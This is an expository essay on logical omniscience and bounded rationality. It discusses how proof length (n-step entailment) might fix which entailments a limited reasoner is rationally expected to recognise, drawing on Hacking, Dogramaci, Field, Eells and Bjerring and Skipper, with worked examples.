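# Proof complexity as a measure of the entailments a bounded reasoner should recognise

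## Logical omniscience, proofs and their cost

Two statements are logically equivalent when each follows from the other. "p and q" and "q and p" are equivalent, and a person who accepted one while doubting the other would seem irrational, or would seem not to understand what "and" means. The Axiom of Choice and Zorn's lemma are also equivalent, given the other standard axioms of set theory (called ZF, after Zermelo and Fraenkel). Yet a student who accepts the axiom and suspends judgement on the lemma has made no such mistake. One explanation is that the proofs differ in difficulty. A few trivial steps lead from "p and q" to "q and p", whereas the proof of the lemma from the axiom is long and takes some ingenuity. On this view, the resources a proof requires determine which entailments a bounded reasoner, someone with limited time, memory and inferential steps, ought to recognise and which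 she may miss without fault.

It is hard to tell from their wording that the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma are equivalent. The axiom, in the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice*, is that for any collection of nonempty sets, no two of which share a member, there is a set containing exactly one element from each. Zorn's lemma concerns a nonempty set in which some members rank above others, though not every two need be comparable. If, for every group of members that are all comparable with one another, something in the set ranks at least as high as all of them, then the set has a maximal member, one with nothing above it. According to the book *The Axiom of Choice*, mathematicians have recorded more than 200 equivalents of the axiom. They do not all look equally believable. The mathematician Eric Schechter repeats Jerry Bona's joke that the axiom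 is obviously true, the principle that every set can be well-ordered is obviously false, and nobody can tell whether Zorn's lemma is true.

The lecture notes *Posets and Zorn's lemma* prove that Zorn's lemma implies the axiom of choice. The proof uses all the partial choice functions on a collection of nonempty sets, each of which picks one element from some of the sets. One function ranks above another if it makes the same picks and more. Any group of these functions in which every two are comparable merges into a single partial choice function that ranks at least as high as each of them, so Zorn's lemma supplies a maximal one. The maximal function must pick from every set, because if it skipped one, adding a pick from that set would produce a higher function. A mathematician can follow this argument in a minute, but someone first had to think of applying the lemma to partial choice functions,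 and the argument would fill many lines in a formal system.

A statement A *entails* B if B is true in every possible case in which A is true, and A and B are *equivalent* if each entails the other. In propositional logic, which builds formulas from letters such as p and q with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", a case is an assignment of true or false to the letters, and a *tautology* is a formula that is true in every case. A entails B exactly when "if A then B" is a tautology, so any question about propositional entailment can be restated as a question about tautologies. The Axiom of Choice entails Zorn's lemma when combined with the axioms of ZF, but not on its own.

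### Omniscience in belief and in credence

Logical omniscience is knowing, or being certain of, every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one knows. Nobody comes close to this, but two standard ways of modelling a thinker assume it.

In his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, Jaakko Hintikka introduced an account in which an agent knows or believes something if it is true in every possible world compatible with her information or her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who wonders whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog. There are four possible worlds: both animals, only the hen, only the dog, or neither. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she hears the hen. The dog never barks, so two worlds are compatible with her information: only the hen, or both animals. There is a hen in both worlds, so she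 knows that there is a hen. She also knows every other statement true in both, however long or complicated the formula that expresses it, including that there is a hen or a dog and that it is false that there is neither.

Bjerring and Skipper set out the general argument in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*. Suppose an agent believes p, and p entails q. Then p is true in every world compatible with her beliefs, and q is true in every world where p is true. So q is true in every world compatible with her beliefs, and the model counts her as believing it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, may well follow from the Peano axioms of arithmetic. If it does, the model counts everyone who believes the axioms as believing the conjecture. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella distinguish two properties: the agent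 knows all tautologies, and her knowledge is closed under implication, meaning that if she knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, she knows ψ. They point out that logical omniscience causes problems for applications as well as for psychology. For example, a model of computer security needs an adversary who cannot factor a large number, so the adversary cannot be logically omniscient.

Probability theory has the same effect on *credences*, degrees of belief that run from 0 to 1. Its axioms, as Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, formulates them, assign probability 1 to every logical truth, forbid negative probabilities, and make the probability of "A or B" the sum of the two probabilities when A and B exclude each other. Now let A entail B. Then A and not-B exclude each other, so

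P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B).

If A entails B, then A and not-B are incompatible, so their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. It follows that P(A) ≤ P(B), so credence in B may not be lower than credence in A. If B also entails A, the credences must be equal. Anyone certain of the ZF axioms would therefore have had to give the Axiom of Choice and Zorn's lemma the same credence even before there was a proof connecting them. Dogramaci finds it intuitive that a rational person could have given such a pair different credences. He adds that rationality hardly required certainty about Fermat's Last Theorem in the past, since the first proof Andrew Wiles presented in public contained an error. Many defenders of the probability axioms answer that logical omniscience is an ideal which people only approximate. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a logical fact constrains a person's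 credences only when she knows that it is a logical fact.

### Competence without omniscience

One can describe an agent who is not logically omniscient simply by listing the sentences she believes. Halpern and Pucella call this the syntactic approach. The list may contain "p and q" but not "q and p". Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, calls a list alone a vacuous solution because it does not explain how or why anyone knows what is on it.

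Such a list omits logical competence, the ability to draw at least the easy consequences of what one believes. Bjerring and Skipper propose asking an agent whether a trivial consequence of something she believes holds. She passes this test if she can say "yes" at once. A person who believes that it is raining, and that it rains only if the streets are wet, should readily answer that the streets are wet. Ordinary explanations of behaviour depend on this ability. A man in fragile health sees heavy snow outside, believes that he should wear a winter jacket when it snows heavily, and puts one on. His beliefs and his wish to stay well explain why he does so only if he can also put the two beliefs together. Bjerring and Skipper concede that people sometimes make mistakes in simple reasoning, so the ability is fallible.

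Aaronson observes that there is no sharp line between what a person knows right away and what she could work out after significant thought. He also discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by noticing that the product is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. Finding the prime factors of 1591 is much harder, although the answer carries the same information. Ease therefore depends on the work a person must do to reach a fact from where she starts, not simply on the fact itself, and a measure of ease would have to measure that work.

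### Proofs and two ways to measure them

A proof is a finite sequence of lines, each of which is a premise, an axiom, or the result of applying a rule from a fixed set to earlier lines. Anyone can check a proof by confirming line by line that each rule applies. For example, a proof of q ∧ p from p ∧ q, where ∧ means "and", can use two rules. One takes either half of a conjunction, and the other joins two lines into a conjunction.

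| Line | Formula | Justification | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ∧ q | premise | 3 |
| 2 | p | from line 1, taking the left half | 1 |
| 3 | q | from line 1, taking the right half | 1 |
| 4 | q ∧ p | from lines 3 and 2, joining them | 3 |

The proof has size 3 if we count steps (applications of rules) and size 8 if we count symbols. The proof in the other direction has the same shape, so proving the equivalence with these two rules takes three steps each way.

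A proof can gain symbols without gaining steps. Replacing p and q with two different formulas of a thousand symbols each leaves the proof at three steps but brings it to 6,002 symbols. The number of steps roughly measures the effort for a reasoner who sees at a glance that a line has the form "something and something else", while the number of symbols measures it for one who has to read and copy everything, as a computer does. The right count depends on the purpose, and a claim about the length of a proof means little until one knows which count is in use.

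By convention, *proof length* means the length of a shortest proof. Needless steps, such as taking p out of the conjunction ten times, can lengthen any proof without making the conclusion harder to reach. The length also depends on the rules. A system with a single rule for swapping the halves of a conjunction would prove the same equivalence in one step each way.

### Truth tables and the classes P, NP and coNP

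A truth table can be used to check mechanically whether a propositional formula is a tautology. The table has one row for each assignment of true or false to the formula's letters, and the formula is a tautology if it is true in every row. Each new letter doubles the number of rows, so n letters produce 2ⁿ rows. Thirty letters need more than a billion rows. A hundred need about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would take some 40 trillion years. Urquhart (2014), in *The Complexity of Propositional Proofs*, complains of propositional logic's "undeserved reputation" among logicians as essentially trivial, and dates the systematic study of how long its proofs must be only to the late 1960s.

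The truth table grows *exponentially*, meaning that the size of the problem appears in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. Growth is *polynomial* when it is no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly n² steps, or about ten thousand for hundred-digit numbers. Computer scientists conventionally call a method efficient if its running time is at most polynomial. Aaronson concedes that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps in practice, but he replies that the convention has matched practical experience often enough for theorists to rely on it.

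Three classes of yes-or-no problems depend on this convention.

- P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that one can check in polynomial time, however hard it may be to find. An example is the question whether a formula is true under at least one assignment: a single row of its truth table settles that it is.
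- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. Whether a formula is a tautology belongs here, since one row where the formula is false shows that it is not.

Every problem in P is also in both NP and coNP. Nearly all specialists believe that P and NP differ, though no one has proved it. The tautology problem is *complete* for coNP, meaning that it is at least as hard as any other problem in that class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this result with similar ones for other logics. A polynomial-time method for recognising tautologies would therefore imply that P equals NP. An omniscient agent who could recognise every tautology without delay would be doing something that most specialists think no efficient procedure can do, even if she reasoned only about propositional logic and not about arithmetic or set theory.

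A proof can certify a tautology, which no single row of a truth table can do, but it is useful evidence only if it is short enough to check. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel raised the problem of deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This problem is in NP because a proof within the limit is its own certificate. Finding such a proof by exhaustive search can be infeasible. Aaronson notes that trying every string of 1,000 binary symbols would mean testing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, which no computer could finish before the universe had decayed into black holes and radiation.

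Complexity classes are of limited use here because they sort infinite families of questions by how the work grows, and a single question has no rate of growth. Aaronson's example is chess. Perfect play on the ordinary board would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps, which is trivially within a polynomial bound because it is a fixed number, yet nobody expects a rational person who has learned the rules to play perfectly. He suggests addressing omniscience by describing which families of questions an agent can answer quickly, but judges that complexity theory has "not yet come close" to solving the problem in general. Proof length has an advantage for single questions, since each entailment has a shortest proof of a definite size once the rules are fixed.

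### The proposal

The proposal is that a bounded reasoner is rationally expected to recognise an entailment or equivalence if it has a proof within a limit on steps, symbols or computing time suited to her resources, and that she may miss it without irrationality if it has no such proof. Bjerring and Skipper give a formal version of the underlying idea. Given a set R of inference rules and a number n, a statement is a trivial consequence of some premises if at most n applications of rules in R lead from the premises to it. With n at 0, nothing counts as trivial, and as n grows without limit, every consequence derivable in R does. Both R and n may vary with the reasoner: an experienced logician sees immediately that "if not q, then not p" entails "not both p and not-q", and a first-year student may not. Bjerring and Skipper use the definition to describe what agents are able to infer. Using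 it as a standard that agents can fail to meet requires a further claim about rationality.

The proposal must make the reasoner competent without making her omniscient. With the two rules for "and" and a limit of three steps, it correctly expects her to recognise that "p and q" entails "q and p", and in any ordinary system of rules a modest limit is too short for a proof of Zorn's lemma. But if we secure competence in the natural way, by requiring that she already believe whatever her beliefs yield within the limit, she ends up believing everything provable from them, because short proofs chain together into long ones.

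## When a rational agent must respect an entailment

If the probability axioms are rules of rationality, every entailment constrains a person's credences, even if nobody has proved it. Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reissued 2012), begins with a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the axioms, she would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than she could win. Hacking proposes applying the axioms only where the agent knows the logical fact. This spares her the computation, but it also allows people to neglect inferences that any reasonable person would make.

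### Personal possibility

A small example makes the proposal easier to test. Nora chairs a committee that is due to vote on its budget tomorrow. She is 95 per cent confident of each of these statements:

- The night train is not running.
- If the night train is not running, Ann will miss the meeting.
- If Ann misses the meeting, the committee has no quorum.
- If the committee has no quorum, the vote moves to March.

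Together, the four statements entail that the vote moves to March. The proof takes three uses of *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Nora has credence 0.8 in their conjunction. But she has not worked out what they jointly entail, and her credence that the vote moves to March is only 0.4. This violates the probability axioms, which require her credence in the conclusion to be at least 0.8.

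Hacking calls a sentence *personally possible* for an agent if she does not know that it is false. Replacing logical possibility with personal possibility weakens two of the probability axioms. A sentence needs to have probability 1 only if the agent knows that it is true. The probability of "A or B" needs to equal the sum of the two probabilities only if she knows that A and B are not both true. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, restate the idea as *personal entailment*. A personally entails B for an agent if she knows that "A and not-B" is false. Her credence in B may then not fall below her credence in A. Nora does not know that her four statements rule out a vote tomorrow, so her credences of 0.8 and 0.4 break none of Hacking's rules.

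In this theory, credences attach to sentences, so an agent can know one sentence without knowing another that is logically equivalent to it. If credences attached to propositions, this would be impossible on the usual philosophical view that logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition.

Personal entailment need not be transitive, even though logical entailment is. An agent may know that A entails B and that B entails C without ever having noticed that A therefore entails C. Hacking intended this. In his sense of "know", a man can know p, know "if p then q" and be perfectly familiar with modus ponens, yet not know q because it has not occurred to him to combine them. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, explains why knowledge should not be required to be closed under modus ponens. Some complete systems of first-order logic have modus ponens as their only rule, so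 closure would make anyone certain of the axioms certain of every first-order logical truth. Skipper and Bjerring quote Hacking's remark that such conditions lead "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge".

### A betting opponent who knows no more than the agent

Hacking denied the charge that his theory excuses people from careful reasoning altogether. He relied on the *Dutch book argument*, a standard defence of the probability axioms. Suppose that Nora will buy or sell any bet at a price that matches her credence. An opponent sells her a ticket for 80p that pays £1 if all four of her statements are true, and buys one from her for 40p that pays £1 if the vote moves to March. Nora is now 40p down. If all four statements are true, the vote moves and the two payments cancel. If any of them is false, she collects nothing and may still have to pay out £1. She therefore loses at least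 40p whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

The opponent in this argument only has to be better at logic than Nora; he needs no extra information about trains or committees. Hacking thought this unfair, because he wanted to treat ignorance of logic like ignorance of fact when judging whether someone is rational. A bettor who loses to someone who has already seen the result is not irrational, and on Hacking's view the same is true of a bettor who loses to someone who has already seen a proof. He therefore revised the argument so that the opponent knows no more than the agent does. Eells finds some support in blackjack for treating the two kinds of ignorance alike. The mathematics of comparing strategies was intractable, so people simulated the game on computers and learned a mathematical fact by experiment.

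Eells objects that this opponent is harmless to anyone who has not noticed her own incoherence. If Nora does not know that her four statements settle the matter of the vote, neither does her opponent, so he cannot tell that the two tickets guarantee him a profit. A person then counts as rational as long as she does not know she is incoherent. Hacking wrote that there "may be a better club to hand" than the usual Dutch book for driving people to reason. Skipper and Bjerring take him to mean an opponent with the same knowledge as the agent, and they agree with Eells that such an opponent does not help.

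The revised argument works against a person who knows that A excludes not-B but bets as if it did not, since she can lose to an opponent with exactly her knowledge. It does not work against a person who fails to combine the things she knows and draw the conclusion, which was the failure at issue. If the opponent had Nora's knowledge and a minute to think, he would find the Dutch book against her, but not one against the person who is unsure about a remote digit of π. These verdicts are right, but they depend on the time he is given and not on the bets. He would find neither Dutch book in a second and both if he had long enough, and the argument gives no basis for choosing a time limit.

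### From knowing to being in a position to know

Dogramaci keeps Hacking's approach but replaces what the agent knows with what she is in a position to know, or "can know" for short. If only actual knowledge counted, a person could avoid a requirement by declining to form the belief. His norm for entailment is that if someone has considered p and q, or ought to have, and can know that p is not true without q, then her credence in q should be no lower than her credence in p. Below, a *known entailment* is one the agent knows or is in a position to know.

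Nora now falls short of the norm if a minute's thought is enough to put her in a position to know that the entailment holds. The norm does not require her to believe that the vote moves to March. Under Dogramaci's companion norm about reasoning, she must either raise her credence in the conclusion or lower her credence in the premises, and must do so because of what she can know about their connection. Nora might find a March vote so unlikely that she begins to doubt whether Ann's absence breaks the quorum.

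Dogramaci also limits the norm to matters that the agent has considered or ought to consider. The limit comes from Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering one's mind in his 1986 book *Change in View*. Anyone who believes that birds fly could infer that birds fly or the moon is cheese, along with endless similar disjunctions, but would gain nothing by doing so. Harman added that a person who recognises a consequence of her beliefs must accept it if she has an interest in it or ought to have one.

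The interest condition can explain an example from David Christensen. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but she is not confident that she is in danger. Cherry shares only the general belief about cubs and has no view about Kelly's danger. Plainly, only Kelly is at fault. Christensen takes the case to favour logical omniscience as an ideal, because a thinker who made no errors of Kelly's kind would be logically omniscient. Dogramaci answers that Kelly is at fault because she ought to care whether she is in danger, whereas she has no comparable reason to care about Fermat's Last Theorem. He finds the same pattern in perception. A person need not form most of the beliefs she could form about what is in front of her, but she must attend to some of it when she walks along a busy pavement.

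Interest alone, though, does not determine which entailments an agent must respect. Number theorists before Wiles had a strong interest in Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody thinks them irrational for having been unsure of it, because it was so difficult to prove. Dogramaci accounts for such cases by assuming that people cannot know remote consequences without a proof but can know what follows by simple deductive steps. His official statement of Harman's condition likewise requires belief only in consequences that are recognised or "simple". He does not define "simple consequence", but he gives a single application of modus ponens as the intuitive case and suggests that a full definition might just list the familiar rules. He does not analyse "in a position to know" either. He therefore assumes the distinction between easy and hard entailments that the theory was meant to provide.

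### Obvious entailments

Field (2009), in *What Is the Normative Role of Logic?*, begins with a complaint that John MacFarlane made in a 2004 lecture. If only known implications constrain us, then the less logic we know, the freer we are to believe what we like. MacFarlane thought this backward, since people study logic partly to find out what they should already believe. Field sees some merit in this, but he does not want every entailment to constrain us. Before Peano constructed a continuous function that maps a line segment onto a whole square, any rational person would have denied that such a function could exist. That denial was inconsistent with her background beliefs about sets, but it was still reasonable.

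Field's compromise is to tie the constraint to *obvious* entailments, whether or not the agent knows that they hold. If A₁, …, Aₙ together obviously entail B, then credences should satisfy

P(B) ≥ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

With one premise, this is the familiar rule that credence in B may not be lower than credence in A. With no premises, it requires credence 1 in an obvious logical truth. With several premises, each lowers the minimum credence in the conclusion by at most the doubt about that premise. Nora has credence 0.95 in each of her four statements, so her total doubt is at most 0.2, and her credence in a March vote should be at least 0.8 if the entailment is obvious. Field states the rule this way because people often have credences in several statements but none in their conjunction. He adds that the rule applies only when the statements are in question, which deals with clutter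 much as Harman's interest condition does.

Which entailments an agent must respect now depends on what counts as obvious. Field denies that there is a general answer, because it varies with the person being assessed and the person assessing her. He accepts this variation, since he thinks that requirements on belief vary in the same two ways. He also says that "obvious" is normative, in that an obvious entailment is one the agent ought to see. The instruction to respect obvious entailments therefore does not help anyone find out which entailments a person ought to see.

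Field's substitute is to list particular rules and apply the constraint to single uses of them, which he says would give the theory a "veneer of objectivity, for better or worse". The restriction to single steps is a problem in Nora's case, because the conclusion about the vote is three steps from her premises. One step leads only to the statement that Ann will miss the meeting, and if Nora has never asked herself about Ann, she has broken no one-step rule. Perhaps she ought to have asked, because the answer bears on something she cares about, but by that standard number theorists ought to ask about every line in a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Field says that a long proof creates at most a chain of potential obligations, each arising only once the reasoner has met the one before it.

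Field goes on to argue that most hard proofs do not create even that. Someone who thinks of "A and B" will find it difficult not to think of A. The step from "everything is F" to "t is F" is perfectly obvious once both sentences are in view, but someone has to think of the right t. Bertrand Russell's refutation of naive set theory depends on choosing the right condition. The naive principle says that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that satisfy it. If the condition is not being a member of oneself, the resulting set belongs to itself if and only if it does not. The derivation is very short, but it went unnoticed for a long time. Field grants that some proofs may be unobvious through length alone, but he considers them atypical of hard proofs. A measure of difficulty that counted only steps would rate Russell's argument as easy.

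### Four notions in one case

Whether Nora's inference is *entailed* does not depend on who is thinking about it. It is *recognised* once she has drawn the connection, *recognisable with the resources at hand* if she could draw it with the time, memory and skill available to her, and *rationally expected* if missing it would be a fault in her. The entailment is the same in every row of the table, but the circumstances differ. In the third row, Omar has read the same four statements in a newspaper and has no stake in the committee.

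| Circumstances | Entailed | Recognised | Recognisable | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, at her desk, has worked it out | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nora, at her desk, has not thought about it | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Omar, at his desk, has not thought about it | yes | no | yes | no |
| Nora, on the telephone, has one second to answer | yes | no | no | no |

The orthodox axioms require credences to fit the first column of verdicts, and Hacking's rules require them to fit the second. Dogramaci combines the third with an interest condition to reach the fourth, while Field's "obvious" refers to the fourth directly. The "no" at the bottom right depends on the assumption that nobody is at fault for missing what she could not have found. Field allows the standard of obviousness to vary with the assessor, so someone who judged Nora by what is obvious to an average adult might enter "yes"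 instead.

### What a measure of proof cost would have to supply

Eells reached the idea of a measure by comparing Hacking with Daniel Garber, who had drawn the line in a different place. Garber wanted to explain how scientists can learn that a theory accounts for facts they already have. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's field equations, and later discovered that the equations implied it. A logically omniscient astronomer would not have needed to discover this. In 1983 Garber therefore proposed that a rational agent must be certain of every tautology of propositional logic, but may be uncertain of logical truths that depend on further structure, such as "all" and "some". Eells replies that this requires the agent to be certain of some enormously complicated tautologies, yet allows it to doubt the trivial truth "for every x, if x is F then x is F".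 Requiring certainty about truths that depend on "all" and "some" as well only produces new examples of the same kind.

Eells concludes that the line between the logical facts an agent must perceive and those she may miss should depend on their complexity. He also suggests that rationality might come in objective degrees, depending on where the line falls for a particular agent, but says that developing such a measure is beyond the scope of his paper.

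Proof complexity could determine which entailments a rational agent must respect, because it can cut across Garber's division. It can also be calculated without first deciding what Nora ought to see, as Field's "obvious" would require, or asking what she has already worked out, as Hacking's "knows" would. It still needs a limit that reflects what a reasoner in her position can do, high enough to hold her to three uses of modus ponens and low enough to excuse the number theorists before Wiles. Given Russell's example, the limit may have to take account of how hard a proof is to find as well as how long it is. Proof complexity cannot settle whether Nora ought to care about the vote. Skipper and Bjerring think that Hacking was right to avoid closure conditions but that his theory lacked an account of what people can infer with limited cognitive resources. They supply one by counting steps.

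## The n-step relation and its formal properties

Counting steps makes the idea of an easy inference precise. Premises *n-step entail* a sentence B if at most n applications of rules in a set R lead from them to B. B is then a trivial consequence of the premises in Bjerring and Skipper's sense. Two sentences are *n-step equivalent* if each n-step entails the other. If modus ponens is the only rule in R, Nora's four statements about the train, Ann, the quorum and the vote 3-step entail that the vote moves to March, but do not 2-step entail it.

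The count depends on a few conventions. Here premises don't add to the count, each application of a rule adds one line, and citing an axiom counts as applying a rule that needs no premises. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, instead lets one application of the rule for "and" yield both halves of a conjunction, so an agent who can take only one step can get from "A and not-A" to the contradictory pair A, not-A. With the usual rule she would need two steps.

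For some choices of R, some consequences of the premises cannot be derived in any number of steps. Bjerring and Skipper give the example of an R that contains only *modus tollens*, which derives "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q". From those two premises, this R yields only "not p", however large n is. So n-step entailment is always limited to what R can prove, which may be much less than what the premises entail.

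### More steps, more premises, other sentences

Every sentence 0-step entails itself, because it is already a premise. Raising n never removes an entailment, since a proof of at most n steps is also a proof of at most n + 1 steps. Adding a premise never removes one either, because a proof need not use every premise.

The property concerning premises, *monotonicity*, would fail for rules whose conclusions new information can overturn. In *Cognitive synonymy*, Berto and Hornischer (2023) describe someone who supposes that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies, but would withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. They find it plausible that the entailments that matter in a person's mental life can be overturned in this way. New information cannot overturn entailments licensed by deductive rules, and Bjerring and Skipper assume monotonicity for their main results.

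N-step entailment also still holds under uniform substitution, which replaces every occurrence of a letter with the same formula. Rules are patterns, so making the substitution throughout a proof turns each step into another step by the same rule. The minimum number of steps therefore cannot rise, though it can fall. With the two rules for "and" used earlier, deriving q ∧ p from p ∧ q takes three steps, but if we replace q with p, the premise and conclusion are both p ∧ p and no steps are needed. The number of symbols in the proof, by contrast, grows with the length of the substituted formulas.

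The number of steps between two sentences therefore doesn't depend on what they are about. If we add to the two rules for "and" a rule that leads from X to X ∨ Y, where ∨ means "or", we can derive p ∧ (p ∨ q) from p in two steps, by way of p ∨ q, and p from p ∧ (p ∨ q) in one. The two formulas are thus 2-step equivalent whatever q is. In Berto and Hornischer's example, p is "John is happy" and q is "extremal disconnectedness is not a hereditary property of topological spaces". Someone who has never come across topology cannot entertain the longer sentence, let alone recognise that it is equivalent to "John is happy". Berto and Hornischer point out that her logic is not at fault, since a reasoner with unlimited deductive powers who lacked the concept would fail too. A limit on steps can therefore be a fair standard only for sentences that the reasoner understands.

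### Adding up the cost of a chain

N-step entailment is not transitive, because two proofs of at most n steps combine into one that may have as many as 2n. In Bjerring's example, the usual rule for eliminating conjunctions leads in one step from (A ∧ B) ∧ C to A ∧ B, and in another from A ∧ B to A, but no single step leads from (A ∧ B) ∧ C to A. Hacking's personal entailment was not transitive either, but for a different reason, which is that an agent may never have put together two things she knows.

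Although the relation is not transitive, the cost of a chain has an upper bound. Let d(A, B) be the least number of steps from A to B, or infinity if R offers no proof. Then

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

This holds because a shortest proof of B from A, followed by a shortest proof of C from B, is a proof of C from A. The shortest proof of C from A is therefore no longer than the two combined. This is the *triangle inequality*, as in geometry, where going from one town to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

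Bjerring and Skipper prove a version for several premises. If an agent can reach p in one step and "if p then q" in two, she can reach q by modus ponens in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The sum is an upper bound, because the proofs of two premises may share lines. From (p ∧ q) ∧ r, it takes two steps to reach p, two to reach q, and one to join them as q ∧ p, for a total of five. But p and q both come from the line p ∧ q, which needs to be written only once, so four steps are enough.

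The two directions of an equivalence may take different numbers of steps. With the same two rules, p ∧ (p ∧ q) leads to p ∧ q in one step, but the reverse takes two, since p has to be on its own line before it can be joined to p ∧ q. The difference can be arbitrarily large. Let T be a tautology that does not contain the letter p and whose shortest proof takes a thousand steps. Then p ∧ T leads to p in one step, but deriving p ∧ T from p requires proving T, and having p does not materially shorten that proof.

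A reasoner who is to recognise an equivalence must manage both directions, so it is natural to charge her for the harder one. Let D(A, B) be the larger of d(A, B) and d(B, A). Two sentences are n-step equivalent exactly when D(A, B) ≤ n. D has the properties that mathematicians require of a distance, if they allow some distances to be infinite:

- D(A, B) is 0 only if A and B are the same sentence, because zero steps lead nowhere except to the premise.
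- D(A, B) = D(B, A), by definition.
- D(A, C) ≤ D(A, B) + D(B, C). By the triangle inequality for d, the cost from A to C is at most d(A, B) + d(B, C), which is at most D(A, B) + D(B, C), and the same holds in the other direction.

N-step equivalence is a relation of nearness, so it need not be transitive. Two sentences can each be n-step equivalent to a third without being n-step equivalent to each other, just as two towns can each lie within ten miles of a third without lying within ten miles of each other.

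In *Hyperintensional semantics*, Bjerring and Skipper instead define the relation by whether the rules prove the biconditional "A if and only if B" within n steps from no premises. They count two steps for A and A ∧ A, one for each direction. They add that the biconditional would take five steps in a common textbook system, because the proof has to introduce and discharge temporary assumptions. Their step counts are therefore not comparable with values of D. Taken literally, their definition also implies that A is not equivalent to itself at n = 0, because "A if and only if A" is not provable in zero steps. Measuring each direction separately avoids this problem.

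### From a conditional to its contrapositive

A small system shows all of this at work. Its rules apply to a whole formula or to any part of one, and each works in both directions:

- exchange X → Y and ¬X ∨ Y, where → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not";
- swap the two sides of a disjunction;
- add or remove a double negation.

The system can turn a conditional into its contrapositive, for example "if it is raining, the streets are wet" into "if the streets are not wet, it is not raining".

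| Formula | Rule that produces it | Steps from p → q | Steps from ¬q → ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p → q | (start) | 0 | 4 |
| ¬p ∨ q | exchange | 1 | 3 |
| q ∨ ¬p | swap | 2 | 2 |
| ¬¬q ∨ ¬p | double negation | 3 | 1 |
| ¬q → ¬p | exchange | 4 | 0 |

There is no shorter route. No rule adds or removes a letter, so every formula on any route contains p once and q once, joined by a single → or ∨. The letters begin in the order p, q and end in the order q, p. Only a swap reverses them, and a swap needs a ∨. Since both ends have an →, one exchange must come before the swap to produce the ∨ and another after it to restore the →, which makes at least three steps.

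Counting negation signs shows that a fourth step is needed. An exchange from → to ∨ adds one negation sign, and an exchange from ∨ to → removes one. A route that begins and ends with → contains equally many of each, so the exchanges leave the total unchanged, as do swaps. But p → q contains no negation signs and ¬q → ¬p contains two. Only a double-negation step can account for the difference, so every route has at least four steps. The other numbers in the table are also minimal, because a shortcut anywhere along the route would shorten the whole route.

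The conditional p → q and its contrapositive ¬q → ¬p are each 2-step equivalent to q ∨ ¬p, but they are four steps apart, so they are not 2-step equivalent to each other. A reasoner limited to n = 2 should recognise that "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and "if the streets are not wet, it is not raining" each amount to "the streets are wet or it is not raining". But she may miss that the two conditionals are equivalent.

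Raising the limit to four would make this pair equivalent, but transitivity would still fail for other formulas. The formula with 2n negation signs in front of p is n steps from p, since each step adds or removes two signs. The formula with 2n + 2 signs is one step from that formula and n + 1 steps from p. So for every n ≥ 1, two formulas can both be n-step equivalent to a third without being n-step equivalent to each other. At n = 0 the relation is transitive because it holds only between each sentence and itself.

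These distances depend on the choice of R. If R included a rule for contraposition, the conditional would be within one step of its contrapositive. A logic that limited nested assumptions instead of steps would allow such a chain to be any length, because it uses no nested assumptions.

### Recognisable equivalence and sameness of content

Different sentences can say the same thing, which philosophers often call a *proposition*. Defining propositions as classes of sentences that a competent reasoner would recognise as equivalent requires a transitive relation, and equivalence within a fixed number of proof steps may not be transitive. If the limit is two steps, q ∨ ¬p counts as equivalent to both p → q and ¬q → ¬p, but those two may be too many steps apart to count as equivalent to each other.

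Bjerring and Schwarz, in *Granularity problems* (2017), argue that the difficulty affects every theory of content, whatever it takes contents to be. They start from Gottlob Frege's criterion that two sentences have the same content if one could not regard either as true and the other as false. This depends on who "one" is. An algebra student may wonder whether "x = ln y" and "y = eˣ" could differ in truth value, while her teacher finds it obvious that they could not. Bjerring and Schwarz then consider a long series of equations in which each is a trivial transformation of the one before, but the last is far from trivially equivalent to the first. By Frege's criterion, each equation then has the same content as its neighbours for a moderately competent reasoner, but the first and last differ in content, which is impossible because identity is transitive.

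One can avoid the contradiction by making contents very coarse or very fine, but neither choice fits the way people talk about thought and discovery. If all necessarily equivalent sentences have the same content, then "2 + 2 = 4" has the same content as "there are infinitely many primes". If every change of wording changes the content, then after Euclid discovered that there are infinitely many primes, he still had to discover that the number of primes is infinite. Likewise, someone who noticed that a friend nearly fell would not thereby have noticed that the friend almost fell.

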